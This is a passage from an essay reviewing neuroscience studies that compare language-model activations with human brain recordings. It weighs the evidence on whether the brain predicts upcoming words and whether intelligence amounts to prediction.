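| fMRI, reading short passages | 0.32 | Nearly 100% | 0.32 | 10% |
| Electrodes, reading single sentences | 0.17 | Nearly 100% | 0.17 | 3% |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.20 | 32% | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the other two and show what the headline result of "nearly 100%" means. The recordings are so noisy that even a score of 100%, the ceiling, means accounting for a tenth of the signal or less. On the stories, which are closest to everyday language, GPT-2 reached only a third of the ceiling.

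An untrained GPT-2 with random weights averaged about 51% of the ceiling, which should also have raised doubts. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer design might itself be brain-like.

In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024), Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues answered the objection that models are trained on far more words than people encounter. They trained GPT-2 models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and found that 100 million, roughly a childhood's worth, was enough for a nearly maximal score on the fMRI passages. Because untrained models predicted reading times well above chance, the researchers doubted that a good match to reading times is much evidence of how a model represents language, and moved those results to a supplement.

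### Other explanations for the match

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, questioned whether the brain must be a predictor because good predictors match its activity. They compared 97 sets of activations from various language programs with fMRI recordings of five people listening to podcasts. How well a set predicted the next word correlated at 0.847 with how well it fit the recordings, which confirms the earlier finding. But a set's usefulness for reproducing the other sets, a measure of how general its information is, correlated with that fit at 0.864. Usefulness for reproducing the activations of an English-to-German translator correlated at 0.780, though none of the listeners spoke fluent German. Inferring the brain's aim from such correlations would therefore also imply that it aims to translate into German.

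Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layer is best at predicting the next word, but the middle layers match brain activity better. In the smallest GPT-2, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing about brain activity that the ninth did not. A defender of the prediction theory can answer that the brain may predict ideas instead of words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible, but they object that nobody has said what such a theory would rule out.

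A more damaging criticism is that Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. Brain signals drift slowly, so sentences read close together produce similar recordings regardless of their content. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a model that represents only which sentences were close together in time. It predicted the fMRI recordings for the passages better than the largest GPT-2 did.

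In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), including Idan Blank, a co-author of the 2021 study, then repeated the main analyses with whole passages, sentences or stories held out. Among models that take context into account, the link between next-word skill and brain score disappeared on all three sets of recordings. Simple features such as a word's or sentence's position, the rate of words and, for the passages, a fixed list of numbers for each word accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 explained. Position and word rate alone accounted for almost everything the untrained GPT-2 explained, so its score was no longer evidence for a brain-like design.

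The simple features still carry some information about language. The fixed lists come from GloVe, a program that learns from how often words occur together, so part of the match supports distributional semantics without involving next-word prediction. Position in a passage may also stand in for content, because some of the passages were organised alike. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these three sets of recordings and note that studies with longer stories and more data often find that better predictors match the brain better. Hosseini and colleagues' result with a child-sized amount of training text is less secure, since it used the same passages and the same random division of the data.

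### Activity before a word is heard

Brain activity that anticipates upcoming words would be better evidence of prediction than a correlation across models. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) played a 30-minute podcast to nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains. They could use the next word to predict part of the brain activity recorded up to 800 milliseconds before the patient heard it. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, the activity before the word matched the wrong guess, and the activity afterwards matched the word spoken.

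In a separate test, 50 people guessed the podcast's 5,113 words one at a time, much as Shannon's subject had guessed letters. They got 28% right, while always guessing "the" would have scored 6%. The probabilities GPT-2 gave to the actual words correlated with how often people guessed them correctly, at 0.79 with 100 words of context but only 0.46 with two. Deliberate guesses therefore depend on much more context than eye movements seem to.

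In *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024), Azizpour, Westner and colleagues reanalysed the same podcast recordings and about ten hours of magnetic recordings of people listening to stories. They also found activity related to a word before it was heard, even after removing the influence of the eight previous words. To test whether this was an early version of the response to the word, they fitted the weights to activity about 300 milliseconds after the word began and applied them to earlier activity. The weights worked only in a narrow window just before the word, and not at all once the researchers removed the overlap between activity before and after it. The early activity therefore does not look like the brain's response to hearing the word.

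They also tested a result from *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues, 2023), which reported that adding information about future words improved brain scores, most of all at a distance of eight words, or about three seconds. *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data* (Yin, Ye and Li, 2024) reported a similar gain. Both studies used fMRI, which blurs several words together in each image. In the faster recordings, adding earlier words helped, but adding the next word helped only after the listener had heard it. Schönmann and colleagues found in 2025 that the method produced similar early signals when used to predict the sound of the speech. A sound recording does not predict anything, so some of the signal must come from regularities in speech itself.

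These experiments weaken the evidence that the brain activates a word in advance, but they don't rule out prediction in general. Azizpour and colleagues assumed that a predicted word would produce the same pattern as a heard one. In Rao and Ballard's model, predictions and errors travel along different connections, so the two patterns could differ.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains: Prediction Scores Are Not Enough* (Jia, 2026) proposed a stricter standard for judging whether a language model aligns with the brain. The model must beat simple and scrambled versions of itself, and its pattern of matches across brain areas must resemble the match between one brain recording and another. Removing a mechanism from the model must weaken the match in the expected places, and the final score must come close to the agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons met any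 of these conditions.

The standard is sensible, but the negative result is weak evidence about brains. Although Jia's method detected an artificial signal planted in the data, only 35 of 414 initial comparisons on real recordings gave a positive correlation. Azizpour and colleagues found positive correlations at every electrode in the podcast data, which Jia also used. Comparing one listener's brain with another's also failed on the podcast data, so a model's failure there means little.

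### Intelligence and prediction

If the brain predicts words, a model that predicts words should match it better than one that doesn't, other things being equal. But as Antonello and Huth point out, a better match doesn't show that the brain predicts words. A translator and a proofreader working on the same novel must both keep track of its grammar and characters, though their aims differ. Similarly, a brain and a language model that process the same sentences can share a great deal of information even if they have different aims. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities better by training identical networks on the same text for different purposes and comparing their brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues considered this in 2021 but judged that doing it thoroughly would take too many resources.

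Most of these studies focus on the brain's language areas, so even a perfect match would cover only part of intelligence. Xie and Alanwar note that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others are thinking. Human intelligence therefore can't consist only of predicting words, although the brain might use other kinds of prediction for those abilities.

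Hale and Levy were right that improbable words take longer to read, and partly right about why, since word frequency and the repair of misread sentences also seem to matter. They made no claim about machines or amounts of data.

It is still undecided whether Friston and Clark's broader thesis is true of the brain. They too made no claim about text or about how much data a learner would need. Rao and Ballard's model also works differently from the GPT models. During perception, each of its levels receives predictions from above and sends errors back up. A GPT model passes information through its layers in one direction, and compares its prediction with the actual next token only after the final layer and only during training.

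Hawkins deserves some credit for saying in 2004 that prediction could be the basis of intelligent machines, and GPT-3 later provided evidence for this. That evidence does not establish the stronger claim that intelligence simply is prediction. Hawkins also expected such machines to copy the cortex and learn from the senses, and so far he has been wrong about both, since GPT-3 did neither.
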